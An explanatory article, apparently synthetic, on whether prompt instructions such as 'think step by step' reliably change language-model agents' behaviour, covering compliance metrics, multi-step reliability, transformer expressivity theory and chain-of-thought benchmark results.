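# Whether instructions such as "think step by step" reliably change what language-model agents do

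## What it means for an instruction to change behaviour reliably

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. The action might be searching a database, editing a file, making a move in a game or sending a message. People steer agents largely through written instructions in ordinary language. Some describe the task, and others describe how to go about it, such as "think step by step", "explore before you commit" or "play safely". Adding such an instruction takes seconds, whereas retraining a model or building software around it can take weeks. Researchers can measure how much the instruction changes an agent's behaviour on average and how far anyone can depend on that change in a particular run. An instruction that has the intended effect on average may still be unreliable in individual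 runs.

### From a prompt to an action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, the example is a sentence about the city of Leiden: the tokenizer keeps the common words whole and splits the rarer name into "Lei" and "den". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure picks one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the sequence, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product:

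P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it produces its next output, and every factor of the product is conditional on it. An instruction acts only as part of the prompt, so it can change the probabilities of later tokens but is not a rule that they must satisfy. Suppose that an agent which buys office supplies has begun a sentence with "First I will", and that the model gives a probability of 60% to "order" and 25% to "compare". Adding "explore before you commit" to the prompt might swap the two probabilities. If sampling then picks "compare", the words that follow will probably be about comparing. In a quarter of runs, though, sampling still picks "order", and the text continues with ordering instead.

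The model also keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a memory-less function that takes a prompt and returns an answer, while its parameters (the numbers set in training) do not change. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the surrounding software adds the earlier turns to each new prompt. An instruction likewise persists only if each new prompt includes it.

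The software around a language model is called the harness, and the model and harness together make an agent. The harness assembles the prompt, calls the model, finds the chosen action in the output, carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Instructions for the whole session usually go in the system prompt, a part of the prompt that the developer writes. By the thirtieth round, the prompt may contain many pages of search results, error messages and the agent's earlier text, while the instruction is still a single line near the top.

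Models differ in how they are trained to respond to instructions. Pretraining on very large collections of text produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it on example requests with suitable responses, and on people's preferences between responses, to produce an instruction-tuned model. This model may or may not write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. "Think step by step" is a request for these steps, and the phrase dates from 2022 research. A reasoning model goes through a further stage of training, usually reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, a program scores the final answers, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The model then writes a long chain of thought without being asked, commonly in a separate section before its reply, called the reasoning trace.

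"Think step by step" can add more to an instruction-tuned model, which might otherwise skip the reasoning, than to a reasoning model, which does it anyway. And if the reward in training depends only on the final answer, the model isn't directly rewarded for following instructions about its reasoning trace.

### Text, accuracy, action and strategy

Adding "explore before you commit" to the purchasing agent's prompt may change the text that the agent writes, so that a remark about comparing several offers appears before each order. It may make the agent's answers more accurate, so that it more often names the cheapest of three quotes when shown their delivery charges. It may change a single action, such as asking a second supplier for a price. Or it may change the agent's strategy, the rule that its choices follow across situations. An agent with an exploring strategy would ask for more quotes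 when prices vary widely and stop when another quote is unlikely to save enough to justify the delay, whether it was buying paper, chairs or printers.

None of these changes guarantees the next. The agent can say it will compare suppliers and then immediately order from the first one. It can always pick the cheapest of three quotes when someone supplies them, but never request three quotes itself. It can also request three quotes every time and still order from the first supplier, which adds an action but leaves the old strategy in place. In principle, an agent might also search more widely without mentioning it in its text.

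Van Duijn and colleagues use the term "knowing-doing gap" for a model that can state the correct method for a problem but then doesn't carry it out. They illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. A person who notices that an opponent always plays rock will play paper, but a model with this gap predicts rock and still plays scissors, which loses to rock.

The choice of measurement therefore limits the conclusions an experiment can support. Text is the easiest to measure. Measuring a single action requires a log of what the agent did. Strategy is the hardest to measure, because an experimenter can identify the agent's rule only by varying the situation. When three is a sensible number of suppliers to ask for a price, an agent that adapts the number to the situation looks the same as one that always asks three. The corresponding term in reinforcement learning is a policy, a function from states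 to actions, which cannot be identified by observing the agent in only one state.

### Effect and compliance rate

Let the behaviour of interest be something that an observer can recognise in the log, for instance that the agent asks at least three suppliers for a price before it orders. The effect of an instruction is then

effect = P(behaviour | instruction) − P(behaviour | no instruction)

in percentage points. The compliance rate is the first term alone, the share of runs with the instruction in which the behaviour occurs.

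Suppose the purchasing agent asks three suppliers in 30% of runs without the instruction and in 70% with it. The instruction raises compliance by 40 percentage points, which closes 57% of the 70-point gap to full compliance. Most people would call that a strong influence. But the agent still disobeys in 30% of runs, and in those runs a buyer who relies on comparing three suppliers' prices won't have all three.

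An instruction's compliance rate and its effect can each mislead on their own. If an agent asks three suppliers in 97% of runs with the instruction and 96% without it, the compliance rate is excellent but the instruction has done almost nothing. If an instruction to stay within a spending limit cuts overspending from 40% of runs to 5%, it has clearly worked, but the agent still overspends in one run in twenty. A developer needs to know the effect when deciding whether to keep the instruction in the prompt, while anyone deciding whether to leave the agent unattended needs to know the compliance rate.

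Both are probabilities, which experimenters can only estimate from a limited number of runs. If an agent complies in three of ten runs without the instruction and seven of ten with it, the usual approximate 95% interval for the effect stretches from about zero to 80 percentage points. With a hundred runs in each condition and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 27 and 53 points. Someone who tries a new instruction twice and likes the results has therefore learned very little about either probability.

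### Why only the instruction may vary

The definition of the effect compares two conditions, which must differ only in the instruction for the comparison to be meaningful. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) makes this requirement exact by treating an agent's trajectory (its whole sequence of model calls, reasoning, tool actions and stopping decisions) as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the task, the model, the prompt, the effort setting, the harness and the execution environment. An instruction's effect is what changes when the prompt changes and the other five factors stay the same. If a team adds "check your work" in the same week that it moves to a newer model, it cannot later separate the effects of the two changes by analysing its logs.

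In their benchmark, the main prompt variants keep the objective, the acceptance criteria and the test command word for word and change only the instruction about how to work. Comparisons run within blocks that share a task, a model and a harness, so a hard task affects both sides equally. One variant merely restates the task, as a control for length, because any added sentence makes the prompt longer and an effect of length could be mistaken for an effect of meaning. Weinberger and Hozez also fixed their hypotheses in advance and set eight tasks aside to check the main findings, since one of eighteen wordings will look best by luck.

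The condition without the instruction needs as much care as the condition with it. "No instruction" rarely means an empty prompt, since the harness may already include instructions to plan or be careful, which leave less for a similar added sentence to change. The size of the effect also depends on the alternative. Comparing "think step by step" with "answer at once" will probably show a larger difference than comparing it with no added instruction, but part of that difference comes from the effect of "answer at once".

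### Six tests of reliability

An instruction changes behaviour reliably if it has a large enough effect in the right direction, and if that effect holds across repeated runs, paraphrases and models, and throughout a long task.

An instruction can change behaviour in opposite directions on different tasks, and an average can hide this. Suppose the purchasing agent handles equal numbers of routine and urgent orders. The instruction raises the rate of asking three suppliers from 10% to 100% on routine orders but lowers it from 50% to 40% on urgent ones. The average rate rises from 30% to 70%, as in the earlier example, even though the instruction makes the agent do worse on urgent orders, which are half of the total.

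How large an instruction's effect must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 70% compliance rate may be enough for a preference about tone, but it is useless for a ban on deleting customer records. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They instead measure compliance with constraints as the share of tasks without any violation, and score the severity of violations separately.

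Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency across repeated runs. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The same measure can be applied to compliance, with p as the share of runs in which the agent complies. In the invented example, if the compliance rate is the same on every task, consistency is 0.16 at both p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, so an instruction with an effect of 40 points would leave the agent as unpredictable as before. An agent that always complies on seven tasks out of ten and never on the other three also has a compliance rate of 70%, but its consistency is 1. It is much easier to manage, because its user can learn which tasks to watch.

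Another measure, pass^k, is the probability that all of k runs succeed. If an agent complies 70% of the time and runs are independent, the probability of five compliant runs in a row is about 17%. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, would be above 99%. Pass@k is suitable when someone can check all the attempts and keep a good one, as with proposed proofs, but not when the agent acts before anyone can check, as when it sends an order.

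Ambiguous instructions, as well as the model, can cause variation between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that an ambiguous instruction leaves room for several reasonable strategies, only some of which meet the evaluator's criteria. For example, "Explore before you commit" does not specify how many suppliers an agent should ask. An agent that asks two in one run and five in the next has arguably obeyed both times, but an evaluator who requires at least three will mark the first run as a failure.

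A paraphrase test changes an instruction's wording but keeps its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate under paraphrase by the original rate and cap the result at 1. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests a slightly broader set of variations, "cousin prompts", which express similar intentions but differ in small nuances. For steering sentences, a ratio of rates can overstate how much of the effect survives rewording. Suppose the purchasing agent complies 30% of the time without any instruction, 70% with the original instruction and 35% with a reworded one. The ratio is one half, but the instruction's effect has shrunk from 40 points to 5.

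Stable behaviour under rewording is evidence that an instruction works reliably only if the instruction has also been shown to change behaviour, because an agent that ignores it altogether is perfectly stable too. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests for this problem in robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written command into movements, by giving the robot a fluent command that belongs to a different task. The drop in success, divided by success with the correct command, is an upper bound on the share of the score that depends on reading the command, since a wrong command can also mislead the robot. If a robot succeeds in 80% of trials with the right command and 60% with the wrong one, at most a quarter of its score depends on reading the command.

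The test over models is whether the same instruction works when a different model runs in the same harness. Developers train their models on different data with different rewards, so models can respond differently to the same words. This matters even to a team that uses one supplier, because the supplier replaces its models while the team's prompts tend to stay the same. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between agents may really be an interaction between agent and task, so an instruction that seems to suit one model may suit it only on the tasks chosen for the test.

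*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that when an agent works over many turns, a misread instruction can affect its later actions, whereas in a question-and-answer test it spoils one answer. Small chances of failure at each step also add up over a long task. Checking only the end state will miss some of these failures, which is why *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring the entire trajectory. For example, the purchasing agent might order paper, ask two more suppliers afterwards and find that it had chosen the cheapest after all. The office would get the best price even though the agent had committed before exploring.

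## What theory says about written steps and obedience

### How written steps add computation

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a fixed stack of layers. To produce one token, the model passes the text through the stack once. Each layer handles all positions in the text at once, so a longer prompt adds parallel work but no extra layers. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits how far the calculation can go in a single pass. But each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the calculation can continue from there.

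Suppose a ball lies under the second of five cups, and the prompt lists four swaps: positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 1, then 1 and 4. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces "5, 5, 1, 4". Each number depends only on the previous number and one swap, so the steps don't get harder as the list gets longer. A model that answers immediately must compute the final position in one pass through its layers. It can reduce the number of sequential steps by merging neighbouring swaps in parallel, the first with the second and the third with the fourth, and then merging the results. Sixteen swaps take four rounds of merging, and a thousand take about ten. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

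Complexity theorists describe such limits with classes of circuits. TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve if each gate can count over many inputs. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though no one has proved it. Tracking the ball is among the hardest problems in NC¹, but transformers that answer immediately stay inside TC⁰ in essentially all known results, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

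Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a limit of this kind for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations, with numbers taken modulo a prime. They assumed that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ and that the model stores its internal numbers with about log n bits of precision for inputs of length n. Under these assumptions, if the number of layers is fixed and the width grows only polynomially with the problem size, there is a problem size that the model cannot solve directly. If it writes the intermediate steps, a model of constant width can solve the arithmetic problems with five layers and the equations with four. The effective depth of the computation then grows in proportion to the number of steps written.

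*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes for an input of length n. A number of steps proportional to log n adds little. With about n steps, a transformer can simulate any finite-state automaton, a machine that has a fixed set of possible states and updates its state after each input symbol. In the proof, the model writes one state per token, as in the cup example. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. These results assume idealised attention, which averages equally over the positions it selects, and a slight generalisation of the usual normalisation between layers. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows under similar assumptions that even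 a modest increase in steps adds power. For example, some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 steps but not with a number proportional to n.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), written steps also greatly improved trained models' accuracy at composing permutations, the general form of the cup problem, especially for models with few layers.

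However, the impossibility results concern growing inputs. They establish that a given model fails at some input length, but not at which length, and a model with dozens of layers has more than enough for four rounds of merging. The loop an agent runs in also gives it extra passes through the model. Even an agent that writes no reasoning sees its earlier actions and their outcomes in the next prompt, and can use them as intermediate results. The theory therefore strongly supports written steps for long serial calculations within one reply, but supports them less strongly for the short decisions that make up much of an agent's work.

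### Reasoning without the phrase

The theorems concern written steps, regardless of what causes a model to write them. Feng and colleagues explicitly do not address which prompt triggers the steps, and two experiments suggest that "think step by step" is only one of several ways to trigger them.

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave models bare questions and changed only how the software selected tokens. It started ten answers, one from each of the ten most probable first tokens, and then took the most probable token at each later step, as it normally does from the start. One question asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The most probable first token led straight to "$60", which is wrong. The tenth led to "We can calculate the price" and, after some steps, to the correct $64.

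Wang and Zhou chose among the ten answers by confidence, which they measured as the gap in probability between the top two candidates for each token of the final answer, averaged over the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's pretrained PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%. Sampling ten answers in the usual way and taking a majority vote reached only 40.6%, because the model was so likely to open with an answer. The step-by-step phrase reached 75.1% with a single output, so it was more accurate and took less computation, but the model already had much of that ability without the phrase.

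A more direct test changes the model's internal state. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, few of them active at any moment. They looked for features that differed between step-by-step and direct prompts, and then raised the chosen ones artificially while the model produced its first token. After that, the model continued undisturbed. One feature was enough in the LLaMA models, while the Qwen and Gemma models needed five and ten. The accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent, were:

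| Model | Features raised | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with features raised | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 1 | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

Raising randomly chosen features in LLaMA-3.1-8B gave only 26.1% on average. In an example from the same model, the most likely first tokens were answers such as "$" and "16" until raising the right feature made "Let" the most likely.

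The direct prompt included an instruction to answer without explanations, so the difference between the direct and step-by-step results overstates what the phrase would add to a prompt with no instruction about reasoning. The experiment also shows that raising the feature's activity is enough to start the steps, but not that the phrase normally works through that feature. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the correlation between the feature's activity and the type of prompt was only 0.14. Suppressing 25 features in Qwen3-4B cut step-by-step accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1%, though the outputs stayed about as long. Such a heavy intervention may have damaged the calculation itself.

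### When the phrase should help

If the phrase works mainly by starting the steps, it should help only where the model would otherwise answer at once. Let a be the share of runs in which the model writes steps without the phrase, and b the share with it. Let s be the accuracy of runs with steps and d the accuracy of runs without. If the phrase changes nothing except whether the steps appear, then

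gain in accuracy = (b − a) × (s − d)

If a model writes steps in 20% of runs unprompted and 90% when asked, and its accuracy is 80% with steps and 30% without, asking for steps raises its accuracy by 35 points. If a reasoning model with the same accuracy figures already writes steps in 98% of runs, asking adds at most one point. The results of He and colleagues fit this pattern. When the prompt already asked for steps, raising the feature as well added 4.8 points in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.4 in the 70B model. Measured gains from the phrase itself provide a further test.

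The second factor can be negative. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 28.7% with the direct prompt and 20.7% with the step-by-step one. He et al. attribute the drop to questions that rely little on multi-step reasoning. But in several of their models, the step-by-step outputs on GPQA averaged about 510 tokens with almost no variation, which suggests that a length limit cut many of them off before the answer. A reasoning model that wrote over 3,500 tokens per question improved from 34.3% to 42.9% with the step-by-step prompt.

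The formula fails for prompts that also teach a method, which "think step by step" does not do. Wang and Zhou found that on some synthetic puzzles, the model copied a procedure, such as writing down the state after every step, from worked examples.

### Why a request can fail

An instruction changes the odds of a behaviour, so the resulting rate also depends on how likely the behaviour was after training. Suppose an instruction multiplies the odds of comparing suppliers by 20. A model that would compare them half the time anyway would now do so 95% of the time, but one that would compare them 1% of the time would reach only 17%. The same instruction would therefore look reliable in the first model and nearly useless in the second.

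Wang and Zhou suggest that models tend to answer immediately because most questions in their pretraining data were simple. Instruction tuning weakened this tendency in the models they tested but did not remove it. They also saw PaLM-2 work through arithmetic from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. Asking for steps would not correct this mistake, because it occurs in the steps themselves.

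The instruction also shares the prompt with other text. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), models had to rewrite a text using a list of word replacements, and each doubling of the list lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43. At that rate, a model that follows a rule 95% of the time would follow it about 84% of the time after three doublings, though an agent's instructions may not behave like replacement rules. Developers may intend the system prompt to override the user's messages, but research summarised in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that models do not follow such rankings reliably and respond more to signs of authority or expertise.

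A developer can make the output less random by lowering the temperature, a sampling setting. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives the usual formula: the software divides the model's score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes behaviour more repeatable, even when that behaviour is disobeying an instruction. With two candidate tokens, a temperature of 0.6 raises a 70% chance to 80% but lowers a 40% chance to 34%. At zero, the likelier token always wins, so an instruction that raises the chance of the right choice from 10% to 40% has no effect.

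### From one step to many

Many instructions apply repeatedly during a task. If an agent obeys at each of n steps with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that it obeys at all of them is

P(all n obeyed) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

With 99% obedience per step, the agent completes 50 steps without a violation in about 61% of runs (0.99⁵⁰). With 95%, it completes 20 steps without one in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰). To complete 50 steps without a violation in 99% of runs, it would need about 99.98% obedience per step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same law for errors in reasoning.

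*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extends the product to steps with different probabilities and assumes that each probability falls towards zero as the prompt grows. It concludes that written constraints must fail in long contexts. The paper does not measure the decline in probabilities, so its proof supports the conclusion only if the assumption is true.

Independence between steps is also an assumption. The exact probability that an agent obeys every step is the chance that it obeys the first, times the chance that it obeys the second given that it obeyed the first, and so on. An agent that averages 95% obedience over 20 steps could obey every step in 95% of runs and none in the rest, or it could violate exactly one step in every run, so that no run is free of violations. The average rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent obeys throughout a run.

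One reason for correlation between steps is that earlier behaviour stays in the prompt. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of models that had to agree on which wires to cut, using a manual. Teams succeeded 79% of the time when the task required one cut. If each cut were independent, they would have succeeded 31% of the time on tasks requiring five. They succeeded 52% of the time, because a team that had made one cut could reuse its way of communicating. These figures are rough, since each model had nine episodes per task variant. Presumably, an early violation of an instruction could also set a precedent and make later violations more likely.

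Pooling different models can produce a similar gap even if passing one constraint is uncorrelated with passing another within any run. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), 15 models passed each of eight simultaneous constraints 40.7% of the time on average, and all eight 5.7% of the time. Raising 40.7% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%. But if one model passed each constraint 70% of the time and another 11%, both independently, their average would be about 40%, and they would satisfy all eight nearly 3% of the time on average, almost entirely because of the better model.

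The same problem affects claims about how failure changes during a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure per unit of task length, so its success rate declines exponentially as tasks get longer. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data cannot show this, because runs on hard tasks fail early and the surviving runs are mostly on easier tasks. If half the tasks carry a 10% risk per step and half carry 1%, the average risk among surviving runs falls from 5.5% to about 2% after 20 steps, even though the risk for each task stays the same. Only repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations.

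What counts as a step also matters. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) criticises the popular argument that long outputs must fail because every token might be wrong. In its model, a few key tokens carry most of the risk. For an instruction, n should be the number of occasions on which the agent could break it. An agent told to ask before deleting files may write 10,000 tokens but have only two occasions to delete a file, so n would be 2.

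### From possible steps to useful ones

The proofs about written steps show that suitable parameters exist, but, as Merrill and Sabharwal note, they don't show that training finds them. Feng and colleagues trained transformers that learned to solve their problems step by step, but they supplied many worked solutions in exactly the right format. A general-purpose model told to "think step by step" has to come up with a suitable format itself. In Wang and Zhou's tests, PaLM-2 often lost track of the state in longer puzzles even while writing steps.

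*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that models make mistakes on long repetitive tasks even when the prompt contains the algorithm, and proposes that this happens because their attention becomes imprecise when there are many similar tokens. In the cup problem, a model that writes the wrong position after 1% of swaps would find the right cup only a little over 60% of the time after 50 swaps, even though a perfect solution is well within its expressive power.

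An agent can write correct steps and still fail to act on them. In the theorems, the answer is the last token of a sequence, and the construction guarantees that it follows from the steps. Training doesn't guarantee this, so an agent can write that the ball is under the fourth cup and then lift the second.

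## Benchmark experiments with "think step by step"

Most of the evidence on "think step by step" comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Researchers give a model the same questions with and without the phrase and compare the share it answers correctly. This can show whether writing out steps makes single answers more accurate, but not whether an agent would act differently during a long task. Most of these experiments also have the model choose the most probable token each time, so they don't measure how its answers would vary between runs.

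### The first results, in 2022

The technique began with worked examples rather than an instruction. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave each model a few solved problems, usually eight, before the new question, a method called few-shot prompting. The standard prompt showed only questions and answers, while the chain-of-thought prompt added the steps that led to each answer. One new question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With the standard prompt, the model answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, reaching the correct answer.

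The accuracies on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, were as follows, in per cent (the sizes of the GPT-3 models are estimates):

| Model | Parameters | Examples without steps | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
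| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse when the examples included reasoning steps. These examples led them to write fluent but illogical reasoning, and they often never reached a final answer that software could read.

Large models didn't improve on every task either. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on problems that take a single operation, and LaMDA's fell from 25.5% to 20.6% on multiple-choice algebra questions.

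Wei and colleagues also tested examples with a row of dots in place of the steps, and examples with the steps after the answer. In both cases, accuracy on GSM8K stayed about the same as with the standard prompt, so the gain seems to depend on the model writing meaningful steps before it answers.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples, which makes a prompt "zero-shot", and used the sentence "Let's think step by step" for every task. Their software placed this sentence at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue from there. It then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and called the model again to get a final answer. Putting the same words in an agent's system prompt probably has a weaker effect, because the model can still open its reply with an answer.

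The main tests used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Kojima and colleagues ran most of them twice, once with an answer phrase tailored to the type of question and once with a plain "The answer is". Each cell below gives the accuracy without the sentence, the accuracy with it, and the difference in percentage points:

| Test | Tailored answer phrase | "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|
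| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7 → 78.7 (+61.0) | 22.7 → 79.3 (+56.6) |
| GSM8K | 10.4 → 40.7 (+30.3) | 12.5 → 40.5 (+28.0) |
| AddSub (easier arithmetic) | 72.2 → 69.6 (−2.6) | 77.0 → 74.7 (−2.3) |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | 12.8 → 91.4 (+78.6) | 53.8 → 87.8 (+34.0) |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 12.7 → 54.8 (+42.1) | 54.3 → 52.3 (−2.0) |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 → 64.6 (−4.2) | 72.6 → 64.0 (−8.6) |

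The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K hardly depend on the answer phrase, but the gain on StrategyQA does. An accuracy of 12.7% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, so the model probably often gave answers that the scoring software couldn't read as yes or no. With the plain answer phrase, both this problem and the gain disappear. Part of the 78.6-point gain on Coin Flip presumably has the same cause.

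On CommonsenseQA, the reasoning steps were often sensible even when the answer was wrong. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model wrote that a toy car is probably in a child's room and that a child's room is probably in a house. It then chose "house", but the answer key had "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered without the steps.

These effects were large, and Kojima and colleagues found gains of similar size in PaLM, which rose from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The smaller models they tried gained little, as in the earlier experiments. But text-davinci-002 still got almost six in ten GSM8K problems wrong with the sentence in the prompt. In a sample of its outputs, Kojima and colleagues found that it sometimes rephrased the question without starting to reason. In other cases it reached the right answer, then continued with unnecessary steps and changed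 the answer to a wrong one.

### How much the wording matters

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith with the same model. All nine that encouraged reasoning raised accuracy, by 28 to 61 points. Accuracy was 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 77.3% with the single word "First,", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 45.7% with "The answer is after the proof". Irrelevant sentences such as "It's a beautiful day" left accuracy at or below the 17.7% that the model scored without any added sentence. A user who picked one of the nine at random could therefore have expected a gain, but couldn't have predicted its size.

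One of the misleading sentences was "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." Accuracy with it was 18.7%. The model was wrong 81% of the time with this sentence and 82% of the time with no added sentence, so by that comparison the instruction did nothing, and the high error rate alone doesn't show compliance. Compared with the plain step-by-step sentence, however, it raised the error rate by 60 percentage points.

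In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automatic search to compare a larger set of wordings. They showed one model a list of instructions with the accuracy each had achieved, and asked it to write better ones. They tested the new instructions with a second model on about 260 GSM8K training problems, added the best to the list, and repeated the cycle for up to 200 rounds. On the test problems, Google's pretrained PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together". It scored only 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two.

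Yang and colleagues also ran some of the wordings on text-bison, an instruction-tuned model of the PaLM 2 family. The GSM8K accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Wording | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way", plus a clause about making sure of the answer | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 | 64.4 |

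The shorter step-by-step sentence leads the longer one by 13 points in PaLM 2-L but trails it by 1.2 in text-bison, a gap small enough to be chance on 1,319 test problems. The evidence for a true reversal is therefore weak, but the shorter sentence's large advantage in PaLM 2-L does not appear in text-bison. The overall gain from adding the instruction also shrinks from 38 points to 8, possibly because instruction-tuned models often write out steps unasked, which would leave less for the sentence to add. The instruction also came before the question for text-bison but at the start of the answer for PaLM 2-L, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of placement from the difference between models.

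"Let's solve the problem" doesn't ask for steps, yet it raised PaLM 2-L's score by 27 points. On the training problems, the opening "Let's do it:" reached 75.1% and "Here you go:" reached 61.3%, against 32.2% with no opening and 33.3% with "The answer is". These results are hard to explain if the model was following the meaning of a request. They fit better with Wang and Zhou's finding that a different first token can be enough to make a model write out steps. Any opening might work if a bare number is unlikely to follow it.

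The best wording the search found for PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", at 80.2%. That figure is slightly inflated because Yang and colleagues list whichever instruction did best on the test problems. More detailed instructions did not always help. On a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, text-bison got 64% of the training questions right with no instruction. A three-sentence description of a method lowered this to 42%, and a more careful description, which the search found 39 rounds later, raised it to 72%.

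*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) applied the same kind of search to Meta's Llama 2 models and found nothing better than "Let's think step by step". The 70-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% on GSM8K with that phrase and 28.0% with the search's result, "The correlation is present". A wording tuned for one model is therefore unreliable for another until someone tests it there.

The effect of worked examples also varies with who writes them. In the 2022 experiments, Wei and colleagues compared examples by three of the paper's co-authors. On the coin-tracking task, where the standard prompt scored 50%, one person's examples raised the score to 99.6% and another's to 71.4%. Two co-authors couldn't write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote examples that let the model do it perfectly.

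Models may have become less sensitive to the wording of step-by-step prompts. A 2024 comparison of four such prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, across seven datasets, generally found only slight differences between them, possibly because an instruction-tuned model writes adequate steps after any of the four. However, results from one small model are weak evidence of a decline in sensitivity.

### Which tasks benefit

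*To CoT or Not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of the subject. The researchers started with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct prompt on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons over 264 datasets. The average gain from chain-of-thought prompts was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all the other categories together, accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompts and 56.1% without.

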